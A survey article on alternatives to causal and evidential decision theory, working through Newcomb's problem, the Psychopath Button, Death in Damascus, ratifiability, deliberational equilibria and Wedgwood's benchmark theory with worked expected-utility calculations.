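# Alternatives to causal and evidential decision theory

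## Why causal and evidential decision theory conflict

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose when she is unsure what will result. Its central idea is that she should compare her options by expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Since the 1970s, philosophers have disagreed about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT), which Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision* in 1965, uses the probability of each result given that the person performs the act. Causal decision theory (CDT), which several philosophers developed during the 1970s in response to a puzzle called Newcomb's problem, counts only what the act would cause.

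The two theories agree about most choices. Carrying an umbrella is evidence that you will stay dry because umbrellas keep people dry, so both theories recommend it on a wet day. They disagree when a choice is evidence about something it cannot affect. In such cases, each theory gives some verdicts that many philosophers find absurd. Dissatisfaction with both theories has led to a series of rivals, most of which start from the same few cases.

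### Acts, states and the two formulas

An agent facing a decision chooses from a set of acts. She has credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1, and she assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much she values it. When the outcomes are sums of money, it is simplest to count one dollar as one unit of utility. A state of nature is a way the world might be that the agent is certain she cannot affect. Exactly one state is actual, and the act and the state together determine the outcome.

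The condition that the agent cannot affect the states matters. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, describe an extortionist who will smash a moviegoer's windshield, leaving her with a $1,000 repair, unless she pays $10. If she divides the possibilities into "the windshield will be broken" and "the windshield will be intact", keeping her money leaves her $10 better off within each, so it can look as though she should refuse to pay. That reasoning is mistaken because paying determines which possibility comes about. The two possibilities are therefore not states of nature, and comparing her options within each one leaves out the payment's main effect.

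Write x and y for acts, s for a state, u(x, s) for the utility of doing x in state s, and P for the agent's credences. EDT ranks acts by V and CDT ranks them by U:

EDT: V(x) = Σₛ P(s | x) · u(x, s)

CDT: U(x) = Σₛ P(s) · u(x, s)

Both formulas multiply the utility of act x in each state by a probability and sum the results. They use the same utilities but can use different probabilities. EDT weights each state by its probability *given that the agent does x*, so the weights can change from one act to the next. CDT weights each state by the agent's unconditional credence in it, so the weights are the same for every act.

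In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow explains that supposing you do x gives you information about both what x would cause and what x merely indicates about matters settled independently of it. EDT counts both. CDT includes what x would cause in state s in the utility u(x, s), which is an average if chance plays a part, and excludes what x merely indicates by replacing P(s | x) with P(s).

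One more quantity sits between the two. The conditional utility of x given y is the expected utility of x by the credences the agent would have on the supposition that she chooses y:

U_y(x) = Σₛ P(s | y) · u(x, s)

EDT's value V(x) is U_x(x), the utility of x on the supposition that x is chosen. CDT's value U(x) is the average of U_y(x) over all acts y, weighted by how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each one. These weights, her act probabilities, cause CDT a lot of trouble.

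### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that divides the theories, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. She knows all this, and that the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever choice people make.

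| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Given that she one-boxes, the probability that the million is there is 0.99. Given that she two-boxes, it is 0.01. EDT's values are therefore:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

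With these prizes, EDT favours one-boxing as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. In Gallow's version, the predictor is right 51 percent of the time and the sure prize is $10,000. One-boxing still has the higher expected value under EDT, at $510,000 compared with $500,000 for two-boxing.

For CDT, let p be the agent's credence that the million is in the box. The predictor acted yesterday and nothing she does now can change it, so the same p goes into both rows:

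U(one box) = $1,000,000 × p

U(both boxes) = $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p) = $1,000,000 × p + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever p is. She does not even need to know p.

Each calculation is supported by an argument that looks decisive on its own. The argument for two-boxing is a dominance argument. If the million is in the opaque box, she gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking only the opaque one. If it is not, she gets $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking only the opaque one. Either way, she gets $1,000 more by taking both. Two-boxing therefore *causally dominates* one-boxing, meaning that it does better in every state of nature. The argument also requires the premise that choosing a causally dominated act is irrational. This premise follows from CDT, because an act that does worse in every state must also do worse on any average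 over the states.

The argument for one-boxing starts from what the agent should expect to receive. If she wants to know how much an act will get her, the natural course is to consider the possibilities in which she performs it. Among those in which she one-boxes, nearly all contain a million dollars. Among those in which she two-boxes, nearly all contain a thousand. To weight the rows by a single p is to give her, when she evaluates two-boxing, a chance of the million that she does not believe two-boxers have. (People who take one box also end up richer, which many one-boxers regard as the plainest argument of all.)

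Redescribing the states does not remove the conflict. Suppose the agent divides the possibilities into "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". With this division, neither act dominates, because two-boxing pays less than one-boxing if the predictor is right and more if it is wrong. But once the forecast is fixed, whether it turns out right depends on what she does, so these are not states of nature, just as the broken and intact windshield were not. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* points out, one accurate description on which dominance applies is enough for the causal argument.

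The conflict can also arise without an uncannily accurate predictor, as when two people who think alike each decide in isolation whether to cooperate with the other. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but each can take her own cooperation as strong evidence that the other is cooperating too. Nozick reported that almost everyone found the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that people split about evenly over which answer was right. Philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey, in which 39 percent favoured taking two boxes and 31 percent favoured taking one.

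### Managing the news

The causal formula first appeared in private correspondence. In May 1972 Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis proposing that expected utility should use the probability that a state *would* obtain if one acted, instead of its probability given the act. He argued that an act can raise one's probability for a desirable state without helping to bring it about, and that "only an ostrich" would treat this as a reason for acting (Stalnaker (1980), *Letter to David Lewis*). Stalnaker added that someone who has just taken both boxes in Newcomb's problem should be ready to bet that she will not get the million. This gives her no cause for regret, because the other choice would have changed the fair odds on the bet but not the contents of the box. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, gave the best-known version of the objection, that EDT commends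 "an irrational policy of managing the news".

Newcomb's problem is hard to use against EDT, since many people think that one-boxing is right. In the smoking lesion case, hardly anyone accepts the verdict attributed to EDT. An agent believes that smoking does not cause cancer, but that the two are correlated because a gene causes both by separate routes. She mildly enjoys smoking (+10) and very much wants to avoid cancer (−1,000). Suppose that her credence in getting cancer is 0.20 given that she smokes and 0.02 given that she abstains. Then V(smoke) = 10 − 200 = −190 and V(abstain) = −20, so EDT appears to recommend abstaining. Yet abstaining would neither change her genes nor protect her from cancer. She would give up something worth 10 to her whichever genes she has, and gain only evidence that she will not get cancer.

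Defenders of EDT, notably Ellery Eells, answer with the *tickle defence*. The gene presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving, and a person can notice this craving (the "tickle") before she decides anything. Once she has noticed whether she has the craving, she already has the evidence about her genes, and lighting a cigarette gives her no more. P(cancer | smoke) and P(cancer | abstain) become equal, and EDT lets her smoke. The same reasoning, applied to the beliefs and desires that the predictor relies on, would make EDT recommend two-boxing. The defence works where its assumptions hold, but Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, identifies two that can fail: that the gene works through desire, and that the agent knows her own desires. EDT requires only that she choose what is best by her beliefs and desires, and people can do that without being able to report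 them. Gallow adds that even an agent who knows her desires may not know how they will lead to a choice. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, models deliberation and reconciles the two theories in more cases than earlier writers had, but they still disagree where the agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her choices.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think the charge of news management is correct but that Newcomb's problem is the wrong example of it, because one-boxing might be right for some reason unconnected with news. Their case has no predictor. Captors toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a red or green light, which is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to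 ensure that any later light is also red. The captors wipe his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he decides the same way each time he sees red. John now sees red. If he does not pay, his credence in torture is 90 percent. If he pays, he may have rigged the red light himself, so it is weaker evidence and his credence falls somewhere between 50 and 90 percent. EDT therefore recommends paying, although this affects neither the coin nor the torture. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that the calculation rests on a disputed view of how to update after memory loss. If one grants that view, the case is a purer example of paying for good news than Newcomb's problem.

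### The Psychopath Button

If these were the only hard cases, the sensible course would be to adopt CDT and live with being poorer in front of Newcomb's boxes. In 2007 Andy Egan published a set of cases that made this less comfortable. In the best known, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without psychopaths, unless she is one herself, in which case she would much rather live. She is virtually certain that only a psychopath would press the button. She is just as sure that if she does not press it, she is not a psychopath. Pressing does not turn anyone into a psychopath; whether she is one is a state of nature. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, gives the case these utilities:

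| | She is a psychopath | She is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | +10 |
| Do not press | 0 | 0 |

Let p be her credence that she is a psychopath. Then:

U(press) = −90p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 100p

U(do not press) = 0

Pressing has the higher causal expected utility whenever p is below 0.1, and it may well be, since most people are not psychopaths and most think it unlikely that they would press such a button. So an agent who follows CDT and has ordinary opinions about herself presses the button, and by doing so acquires overwhelming evidence that she has just killed herself. Most people who consider the case judge that she should not press it.

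EDT recommends not pressing the button, since V(press) is about −90 and V(do not press) is 0. Wedgwood sides with CDT about Newcomb's problem and with EDT about the button, as do many other philosophers.

Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases do not refute CDT unless Newcomb's problem and its relatives do, and *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* defends CDT by appeal to what causalists already accept about Newcomb problems. The comparison has some force, because causalists agree that an act's being bad news about the state of the world is no reason against it, and pressing is bad news of exactly that sort. But a two-boxer who becomes certain that she is taking both boxes still thinks that taking both is better, whereas an agent who becomes certain that she is pressing the button thinks that pressing is worse. For that agent, U_press(press) is −90 and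 U_press(do not press) is 0.

### Death in Damascus and instability

That difference is clearest in a case from Allan Gibbard and William Harper's 1978 paper on causal decision theory, which Armendt (2019) quotes at length in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death will be waiting in whichever city is named in an appointment book, which was drawn up weeks ago from reliable predictions. The man lives if he is in the other city.

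Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let the prediction be 90 percent reliable for each city. The man's credences about where Death is waiting depend on where he thinks he himself will go. If a is his act probability for Aleppo, his credence that Death is in Aleppo is 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a), or 0.1 + 0.8a. Hence:

U(Aleppo) = 9 − 8a

U(Damascus) = 1 + 8a

Suppose he starts out inclined to stay, with a = 0.2. Aleppo scores 7.4 and Damascus 2.6, so by CDT he should flee. He decides to go, and a rises to, say, 0.9. But now he has reason to think that the book says Aleppo. Aleppo's score drops to 1.8, Damascus's rises to 8.2, and CDT favours staying. If he changes his mind again, the scores change again. A decision is *unstable* when CDT's advice changes in this way as the agent grows confident of what she will do. The man has no reason to reconsider only at a = 0.5, where both cities score 5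 and CDT gives him no guidance about which to pick. If the predictor is better at one city than the other, this point moves but still exists. In Gallow's version, the prediction is right 90 percent of the time about people who go to Damascus and only 60 percent of the time about people who go to Aleppo, and CDT's advice switches at a = 0.8. A man who cares about his life seems to have an excellent reason to go to Aleppo in that version, because he is four times as likely to survive there (40 percent against 10). But CDT's ranking at any moment depends on how likely he thinks he is to go.

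Newcomb's problem is stable, even though act probabilities matter there too. With the 99 percent predictor, and b as the agent's probability of taking both boxes, U(one box) is 990,000 − 980,000b and U(both boxes) is 991,000 − 980,000b. As b rises, both utilities fall by the same amount, so taking both boxes always stays $1,000 ahead. The Psychopath Button is unstable. The agent believes she is a psychopath if and only if she presses, so p is also her probability of pressing. CDT favours pressing while that probability is below 10 percent and stops favouring it once the probability reaches 10 percent.

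Armendt uses this to reply to Egan. He argues that the first recommendation was right for the agent's beliefs at the time, and that critics are wrong to hold CDT to it after her beliefs have changed. Pressing seems foolish to us, on his account, because we take the next step in her deliberation for her, but CDT includes that step too. The reply answers the charge that CDT commits her to pressing no matter what. It leaves open what she should do when every firm intention undermines itself, so that neither act is *ratifiable*. An act is ratifiable if it still looks at least as good as the alternative, supposing she chooses it.

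When the agent also has a safe option, it is harder to blame the difficulty on the oddity of the cases. In an example from Spencer and Wells, a reliable predictor called the Frustrater has divided $100 between boxes A and B. If it predicted that the agent would take A, it put all the money in B, and if it predicted B, it put all the money in A. She may instead take an envelope containing $40, and if the Frustrater predicted that, each box holds $50. The boxes always contain $100 in total, so their causal expected utilities add up to 100, and at least one of them is worth 50 or more whatever her credences. CDT therefore never permits taking the envelope, yet anyone who takes a box should expect to find it empty. Spencer and Wells judge that the envelope is the only rational choice, and they argue from cases of this kind that the principle of causal dominance is false, though they still support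 taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem on other grounds.

### Where a new theory can differ

Switching between CDT and EDT does not help someone who wants to take both boxes and leave the button alone. EDT tells her to leave the button alone but to take only one box. CDT tells her to take both boxes, but it tells her not to press the button only if she already thinks it more than 10 percent likely that she is a psychopath. Someone who prefers one box can keep EDT, but she must accept its advice in the smoking lesion case (if the tickle defence fails) and the loss of John's dollar.

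The two formulas nevertheless share assumptions, which are as open to revision as the points on which they differ. Wedgwood observes that both are versions of expected utility theory, because both average the plain utility of outcomes. A new theory can replace that measure of value, for example by comparing an act with its alternatives within each state. It can change the probabilities, which need not be P(s) throughout or P(s | x) throughout. It can also change what is being chosen. In both formulas, x is a single act, evaluated at the moment of choice, after the predictor has made its prediction. An agent might instead evaluate her decision procedure, or a plan she could have settled on before the prediction.

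## Ratifiability and deliberating until beliefs settle

The most conservative way to deal with these cases is to keep a standard formula and add the condition that a choice must still look right to the person who has made it. Jeffrey proposed such a condition in 1983, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. Newcomb's problem had convinced him that the act that would be the best news is sometimes the wrong choice, and he hoped to correct his theory without abandoning it. He suggested that an agent should evaluate her options by the credences she expects to have once she has decided, and choose only an act she would still endorse then.

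### Jeffrey's test

Jeffrey described ratifiable acts informally. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, supplies an exact definition, which in terms of conditional utility is:

x is ratifiable if and only if U_x(x) ≥ U_x(y) for every alternative y.

The subscript is x on both sides: the agent judges x and its rivals alike by the credences she would have once she had settled on x. In Newcomb's problem with the 99 percent predictor, the results are:

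| She settles on | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Someone who has settled on one box thinks the million is almost certainly there and that she would gain $1,000 by taking the other box too. One-boxing is therefore not ratifiable. Two-boxing is, since someone who has settled on both boxes expects that she would lose $1,000 by taking only one. Jeffrey's condition gives the causalist's answer, but not by purely evidential means. As Skyrms points out, the definition makes sense only if someone has first separated the acts from states they do not influence, which takes causal judgement.

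In the Psychopath Button, neither option meets the condition. Pressing fails because an agent who is certain that she will press thinks it better not to. Not pressing also fails, because an agent who has decided not to press is confident that she is not a psychopath, and given that confidence she ought to press. With Wedgwood's utilities, and treating the evidence as conclusive, U_do not press(do not press) is 0 and U_do not press(press) is +10.

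Skyrms considers an agent who is certain that she will maximise expected utility when the time comes, and who knows how she would break a tie. He proves that, under modest assumptions about how she learns, she must also be certain that she will choose a ratifiable act. When no act is ratifiable, an agent therefore cannot consistently have both kinds of self-knowledge.

Even when an option meets the condition, it can be a bad choice. Schwarz, in *Back to ratificationism?*, illustrates this point, which is due to Skyrms, with a black box and a white box filled by a nearly perfect predictor. If she predicted that the agent would open the black box, she put $2 in it and $1,000,000 in the white one. If she predicted white, she put $1 in the white box and $1,000 in the black one. The agent may also open neither box and receive one cent, and if the predictor foresaw that, both boxes are empty. Opening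 neither is the only ratifiable option, because an agent who has settled on it expects both boxes to be empty. Yet the agent could be practically sure of getting at least a dollar by opening either box.

Other cases have too many ratifiable acts. Skyrms describes a "nice demon" who rewards the agent only if she does what he predicted, with 1 unit for the first act and 2 for the second. Both acts are ratifiable, even though the first yields half as much. A further rule could decide between them, for instance by choosing the ratifiable act with the highest U_x(x). No rule for ranking ratifiable acts helps when there are none, which is one reason some later theories treat ratifiability as a matter of degree.

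### Deliberation in small steps

Skyrms's own remedy was to model how an agent's beliefs change while she deliberates. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce later built versions of CDT on his model. A variant of Death in Damascus from Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* illustrates the model. The agent values her life at $1,000. She can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death, a perfect predictor, fixed his destination yesterday.

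Let q be her credence that she will stay. Since Death is never wrong about her, q is also her credence that he will be in Damascus. So:

U(stay) = 1,000 × (1 − q)

U(flee) = 1,000 × q − 1

Suppose she begins 90 percent confident that she will stay. Staying then has an expected utility of 100, and fleeing has 899. Under the simple form of CDT she should go to Aleppo at once, but Joyce thinks she has not finished deliberating. She believes that she does whatever has the highest expected utility, so when she finds that fleeing scores higher, she should become more confident that she will flee. She should then also think it more likely that Death is in Aleppo, which changes both scores. She loses nothing by using this information, and Joyce holds that a rational agent uses all such information before she acts.

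She therefore lowers q a little and calculates again. It matters that she moves gradually, since if she leapt to certainty each time she would swing between the two cities for ever. Some points she might pass through are:

| Credence in staying | U(stay) | U(flee) | What she does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 899 | Lowers her credence in staying |
| 0.7 | 300 | 699 | Lowers it again |
| 0.55 | 450 | 549 | Lowers it again |
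| 0.5005 | 499.5 | 499.5 | Stops |

If she had started below 0.5005, staying would have scored higher and her credence would have risen to the same point. That point is a *deliberational equilibrium*, a set of credences that her calculations give her no reason to change. It is slightly above one half because of the dollar. When a decision is stable, the process ends in certainty. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a causalist grows steadily more confident that she will take both boxes.

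The Psychopath Button has an equilibrium too, at the 10 percent credence in pressing where CDT's advice changes. Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, uses slightly different numbers. Being killed is worth −100, and pressing makes it only 90 percent likely that the agent is a psychopath. Pressing and refraining are then equal when his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11, which requires a credence of 10/99, or about 10.1 percent, that he will press. (Arntzenius prints 10/110 for pressing and 9/110 for being a psychopath, but at those credences pressing would still be slightly better.)

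Schwarz likes the model but doubts some of its details. It is not obvious why discovering that an act looks better should make someone *very slightly* more confident of doing it, or what rule should set the increase. And if a problem has several equilibria, an agent can settle on a poor one because of her starting point.

### What the resting point tells the agent to do

An agent whose deliberation has settled at 0.5005 must still choose where to be tomorrow. People who accept the model disagree about what it implies for her choice.

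Arntzenius came to the model through a worry about regret. Whichever way an agent decides about the psychopath button, she at once wishes she had decided otherwise. Arntzenius thinks that a rational person should not be able to foresee such regret, a maxim he names after the singer Edith Piaf. On his view, decision theory evaluates only the credences an agent has about her acts at the end of deliberation. If she ends at 0.5005, she is rational, and the theory does not evaluate whether she then stays or goes. He admits that this view is "odd, to say the least". He prefers it to the idea that she chooses probabilities for her acts, since people rarely carry a suitable chance device, and someone who did would face a different decision with more options.

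Joyce thinks the theory does evaluate acts, and that at equilibrium either city is permissible. The two are equally good by the agent's final credences, so she may pick one arbitrarily. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, tentatively prefers Joyce's version and argues that Arntzenius's proposal relies in many cases on a mistaken calculation of expected utility. William Harper held in 1986 that the agent must randomise in the equilibrium proportions, using a chance device or making herself into one. Schwarz thinks the right outcome is for her to remain undecided. He is also tempted to count states of indecision among the agent's options, in which case one of these states is ratifiable even when no ordinary act is.

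Levinstein and Soares find it hard to accept Joyce's view that it is rational to pay $1 to go to Aleppo while being certain of dying there. A traveller who flees would have lived if she had stayed, but she also knew that everyone who stays dies. In the psychopath button case, Joyce's CDT no longer requires a woman with an ordinary opinion of herself to press the button without further deliberation. But it still permits her to press, since both options are worth 0 at equilibrium, and this will not satisfy anyone who thought that pressing was plainly wrong.

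### Murder Lesion

In both of those examples the agent's choice is nearly conclusive evidence. In Joyce's 2012 case Murder Lesion, the choice is weaker evidence. An agent has a gun aimed at a despot, Alfred, and cares only about whether shooting will make life in her country better. Hitting him would make it better, but missing would enrage him. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that makes people bolder but also makes their hands shake. Eighty percent of people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss, while 10 percent of people without it shoot, and they always hit.

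| | She has the lesion | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot | −30 | +10 |
| Do not shoot | 0 | 0 |

If m is her credence that she has the lesion, shooting is worth −30m + 10(1 − m), which is 10 − 40m. At the population rate of 20 percent, this is +2, so the simple form of CDT recommends shooting. Among a hundred people in her position, 16 of the 20 with the lesion shoot, and so do 8 of the 80 without it. Two thirds of those who shoot therefore have the lesion, compared with 4 of the 76 who do not. Shooting is worth about −16.7 on the supposition that she shoots and about +7.9 on the supposition that she does not, so neither option is ratifiable. EDT recommends not shooting.

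Joyce's agent deliberates until shooting and refraining are equally good, which happens when 10 − 40m = 0, so m is 0.25. If r is her probability of shooting, her credence in the lesion is:

m = (2/3) × r + (1/19) × (1 − r)

Setting m to 0.25 gives r = 9/28, or about 32 percent.

A CDT agent's credence in having the lesion always settles at 25 percent, because the payoffs alone determine the point at which the options are equal. The probability that the agent shoots also depends on the correlation between shooting and the lesion. It is 32 percent at the frequencies Joyce gives, and it approaches 25 percent as the correlation becomes perfect. Levinstein and Soares confuse these two quantities when they state that the agent shoots with 25 percent probability however strong the correlation.

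Levinstein and Soares's complaint still holds after the correction. With Joyce's frequencies, agents who shoot 32 percent of the time lose about 5.4 on average, and with a near-perfect correlation the loss rises to about 7.5. Agents who never shoot lose nothing. A causalist can answer that the lesion causes the harm and that not shooting doesn't cure it. The theory Levinstein and Soares favour also recommends shooting on one reading of the case.

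### A coin that Death cannot predict

Allowing for deliberation makes CDT's advice in unstable cases less reckless. But Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) describes a case where a CDT agent who deliberates still turns down what looks like her only chance of survival. In Levinstein and Soares's version, going to Aleppo is free, and a man called Rhinehart offers to sell the traveller a truly random coin for $1. If she buys it, the toss decides where she goes. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land. If she does not buy it, he predicts her destination perfectly.

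Half of the people who buy the coin survive, and everyone else dies. EDT values buying it at $499 and each city at nothing. For CDT, let d be her credence that Death is in Damascus:

U(stay) = 1,000 × (1 − d)

U(flee) = 1,000 × d

U(buy the coin) = 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = 499

As with the Frustrater's boxes, the first two values add up to a fixed total, here 1,000, so one of them is always at least 500 and CDT never recommends buying the coin. Deliberation does not help, because it settles with the agent evenly divided between the cities and sure that she will not buy. Buying is not ratifiable either, because an agent who has decided to buy thinks Death equally likely to be in either city, so she would expect to do better by going to one of them and saving her dollar.

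The obvious causalist reply is that she does not need Rhinehart. If deliberation leaves her evenly divided, something has to break the tie, and from where she stands the tie-breaker is as random as a coin and costs nothing. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation defending CDT, adds that she could also toss the dollar she was about to hand over. Whether this saves her depends on whether Death can predict her tie-breaker. Schwarz works through the possibilities in a blog post that shares Ahmed's title, *Dicing with death*. In the dollar amounts used here, his results are:

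| What Death can predict | Average for a CDT agent | Average for an EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-breaker | 500 | 499 |
| The coin but not the tie-breaker | 500 | 0 |
| The tie-breaker but not the coin | 0 | 499 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The CDT agent does better in two of the four versions. Ahmed's objection depends on the third version, which Levinstein and Soares stipulate. In this version, a mental coin may look random to the traveller, but Death can foresee how it falls, since otherwise he would not be a nearly perfect predictor of where she goes.

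Schwarz has a separate answer for this version. If Death can predict how her indecision will end, an undecided traveller is certain to die. By her own credences, setting out for either city would give her an even chance of survival, so indecision is worse than any of the acts she is undecided between, and her deliberation cannot settle there. He concludes that CDT here permits no choice and no state of indecision either, which he concedes is "a little awkward". To make this easier to accept, he changes the case so that tossing the coin means losing both arms. Someone who is confident that she will toss it must then think that walking straight to Aleppo offers the same chance of survival with her arms intact. He also suggests ranking the states that are not equilibria by how good each looks to an agent who is in it. Deciding to toss the coin ranks highest, but the ranking is an addition to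 CDT, and it gives Ahmed the verdict he wanted.

Lu questions whether the third version makes sense. Death might predict the traveller by simulating her reasoning, but a perfect simulation would only reach the same even division that she does, leaving the tie unbroken. He might instead extrapolate from her past, but she has never been in this position before. The story therefore needs more explanation than Ahmed gives it, though Lu's objection doesn't rule one out, since whatever breaks the tie is presumably some process in her brain that Death could also know about.

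Lu also compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99 percent of shots. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of her kick but leaves her with a small scar. She should use it if the goalkeeper reads her movements up to the last moment. But if he chose his side when she walked onto the pitch and has kept his eyes shut since, Lu thinks she would get nothing from it but the scar. Lu thinks Death is like this second goalkeeper. The comparison is persuasive mainly because it is hard to believe that a goalkeeper with his eyes shut would keep saving 99 percent of kicks. A kicker who did believe it, and who knew that he stops only half of the randomised ones, would be in the same position as the agent in Ahmed's case.

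### When evidentialists deliberate

EDT can take account of deliberation too. According to the tickle defence, an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires already has the evidence that her act would otherwise provide. Huttegger, in his paper in *Philosophers' Imprint*, asks whether deliberation could actually bring her to that point. For Newcomb's problem, let g be the gap between the probability of the million given that she takes one box and its probability given that she takes both. Then:

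V(one box) − V(both boxes) = 1,000,000 × g − 1,000

EDT favours one box as long as g is above 0.001. With the 99 percent predictor, g starts at 0.98. If g never changes, deliberating only makes an evidentialist surer that she will take one box.

The tickle defence implies that g should shrink as she reflects. Skyrms modelled this in the 1980s by letting g depend on how certain she is of her choice. In his model, g is large while she is undecided and falls to zero as she approaches certainty either way. He found that she often gets stuck. If she starts out undecided, she moves towards one-boxing and g falls. When g reaches 0.001, the two acts are equally good, so she stops, nearly certain that she will take one box.

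Huttegger changes this by letting g keep shrinking when the two acts tie in expected value. The agent can still learn more about her own reasons as long as her act is evidence about the box. Once she learns a little more, g drops below 0.001 and two-boxing becomes the better act by EDT's own formula, so she starts moving toward two-boxing instead. From every starting point between the extremes, she ends up certain that she will take both boxes.

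The result depends on how much she can learn by reflecting. Huttegger says that an agent acts "with integrity" when only her credences, her utilities and the decision rule she accepts determine her choice. If she thinks that the predictor knows something about how she chooses that she cannot discover by thinking, g may stay above 0.001 and she may go on favouring one box. Huttegger does not call that belief irrational, but he thinks it puts her in an uncomfortable position, because she then expects factors other than her own reasons to influence what she does. Many versions of Newcomb's problem seem to put her in that position, because they specify the predictor's record of success but not what he knows.

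Even an agent with integrity need not agree with CDT about every problem. Skyrms proves that no coherent and continuous model of deliberation can make CDT and EDT agree from every starting point, using the nice demon as his counterexample. If the demon is infallible, EDT values the first act at 1 and the second at 2 throughout deliberation. If the agent still settles on the first act, CDT values the first at 1 and the second at 0, so the two theories rank the acts in opposite orders.

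*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) applies Huttegger's model to a version of the Death in Damascus problem in which survival is worth 10 and fleeing reduces the payoff by 1. Suppose the agent has deliberated until her choice is no longer evidence about where Death is. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is then better however likely the million is. Here, staying is better if the probability that Death is in Damascus is below 0.55, and fleeing is better if it is above. That probability depends on her initial beliefs and on exactly how she learned about herself while deliberating, so two evidentialists who both deliberate as Huttegger describes can make different choices.

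## Wedgwood's benchmark theory

Wedgwood thinks the Psychopath Button shows that a rational choice need not be ratifiable. Neither act in that case is ratifiable, so the agent has no rational choice under Jeffrey's condition, yet it seems clear to Wedgwood that she can rationally leave the button alone. He allows that Death in Damascus may be a real paradox in which no choice is rational. His benchmark theory changes the standard formula to which Jeffrey added a condition. It weights each state of nature by its probability given the act, as EDT does, but replaces the act's utility in each state with its *comparative value*, which measures how much better or worse the act is than the others available in that state.

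### Why the probabilities depend on the act

The argument for conditional probabilities begins with belief. The sentence "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" could be true of someone, and her evidence could even make it nearly certain. But if she came to believe it, it would be false, because she would then believe that it was raining. Wedgwood thinks that believing it is irrational because its probability is low *on the supposition that she believes it*. He concludes that probabilities of this conditional kind should guide all our beliefs.

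Wedgwood argues that a person deciding what to do wants an act that will turn out well if she chooses it, so she should judge each act by the probabilities she would have on the supposition that she chooses it. He sets aside cases where she might choose an act and then fail to carry it out.

The analogy supports less than Wedgwood needs. Believing the sentence about the rain makes it false, and a causalist already counts whatever a choice brings about. The example includes no choice that is evidence about something it does not influence, which is the kind of choice in dispute. Wedgwood considers a more causal explanation of the example, on which the believer should ask how probable it is that the sentence *would* be true if she believed it. He rejects this explanation because David Lewis proved in 1976 that the probabilities of such conditionals need not be coherent in the way a person's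 credences must be. But this objection does not apply to CDT as stated earlier, which uses only ordinary credences in states.

Pressing the button looks foolish because the agent is very likely to be a psychopath if she presses it and very unlikely to be one if she does not. Wedgwood's other, more direct argument is that any theory able to explain this judgement must therefore use those two probabilities. This will persuade people who share the judgement, but not a defender of CDT who has already given up that judgement.

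### Gandalf's principle

Gandalf's principle is that an option's merit in a state of nature depends only on how it compares with the other options in that same state. The name comes from Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, where Frodo wishes that the evil he has to face had not returned in his lifetime, and Gandalf answers that we have to decide only "what to do with the time that is given us". Wedgwood identifies this "time" with the actual state of nature. The agent cannot affect which state she is in. To choose well, she needs to know which of her options are better than the others in that state, not how pleasant the state is.

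This lets Wedgwood explain what is wrong with one-boxing. The evidentialist compares the $1,000,000 that one-boxers usually get with the $1,000 that two-boxers usually get. Under Gandalf's principle this comparison is irrelevant, because the first sum belongs to a state in which the opaque box is full and the second to a state in which it is empty. The relevant comparison is within each state, where taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.

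CDT already satisfies the principle. If the predictor promises a consolation prize of $1,000,000 to everyone whose opaque box is empty, however many boxes they take, taking both boxes still yields $1,000 more in each state, so CDT still favours it by $1,000. EDT, however, switches to recommending both boxes. Taking one box is now worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000, because the prize makes up for the empty box. Wedgwood compares this with the economist Amartya Sen's point that, when the population is fixed, a utilitarian needs to compare only people's gains and losses, not how well off they are overall. The states in CDT are like a fixed population because their probabilities are the same for every act, whereas in EDT the probabilities change with the act.

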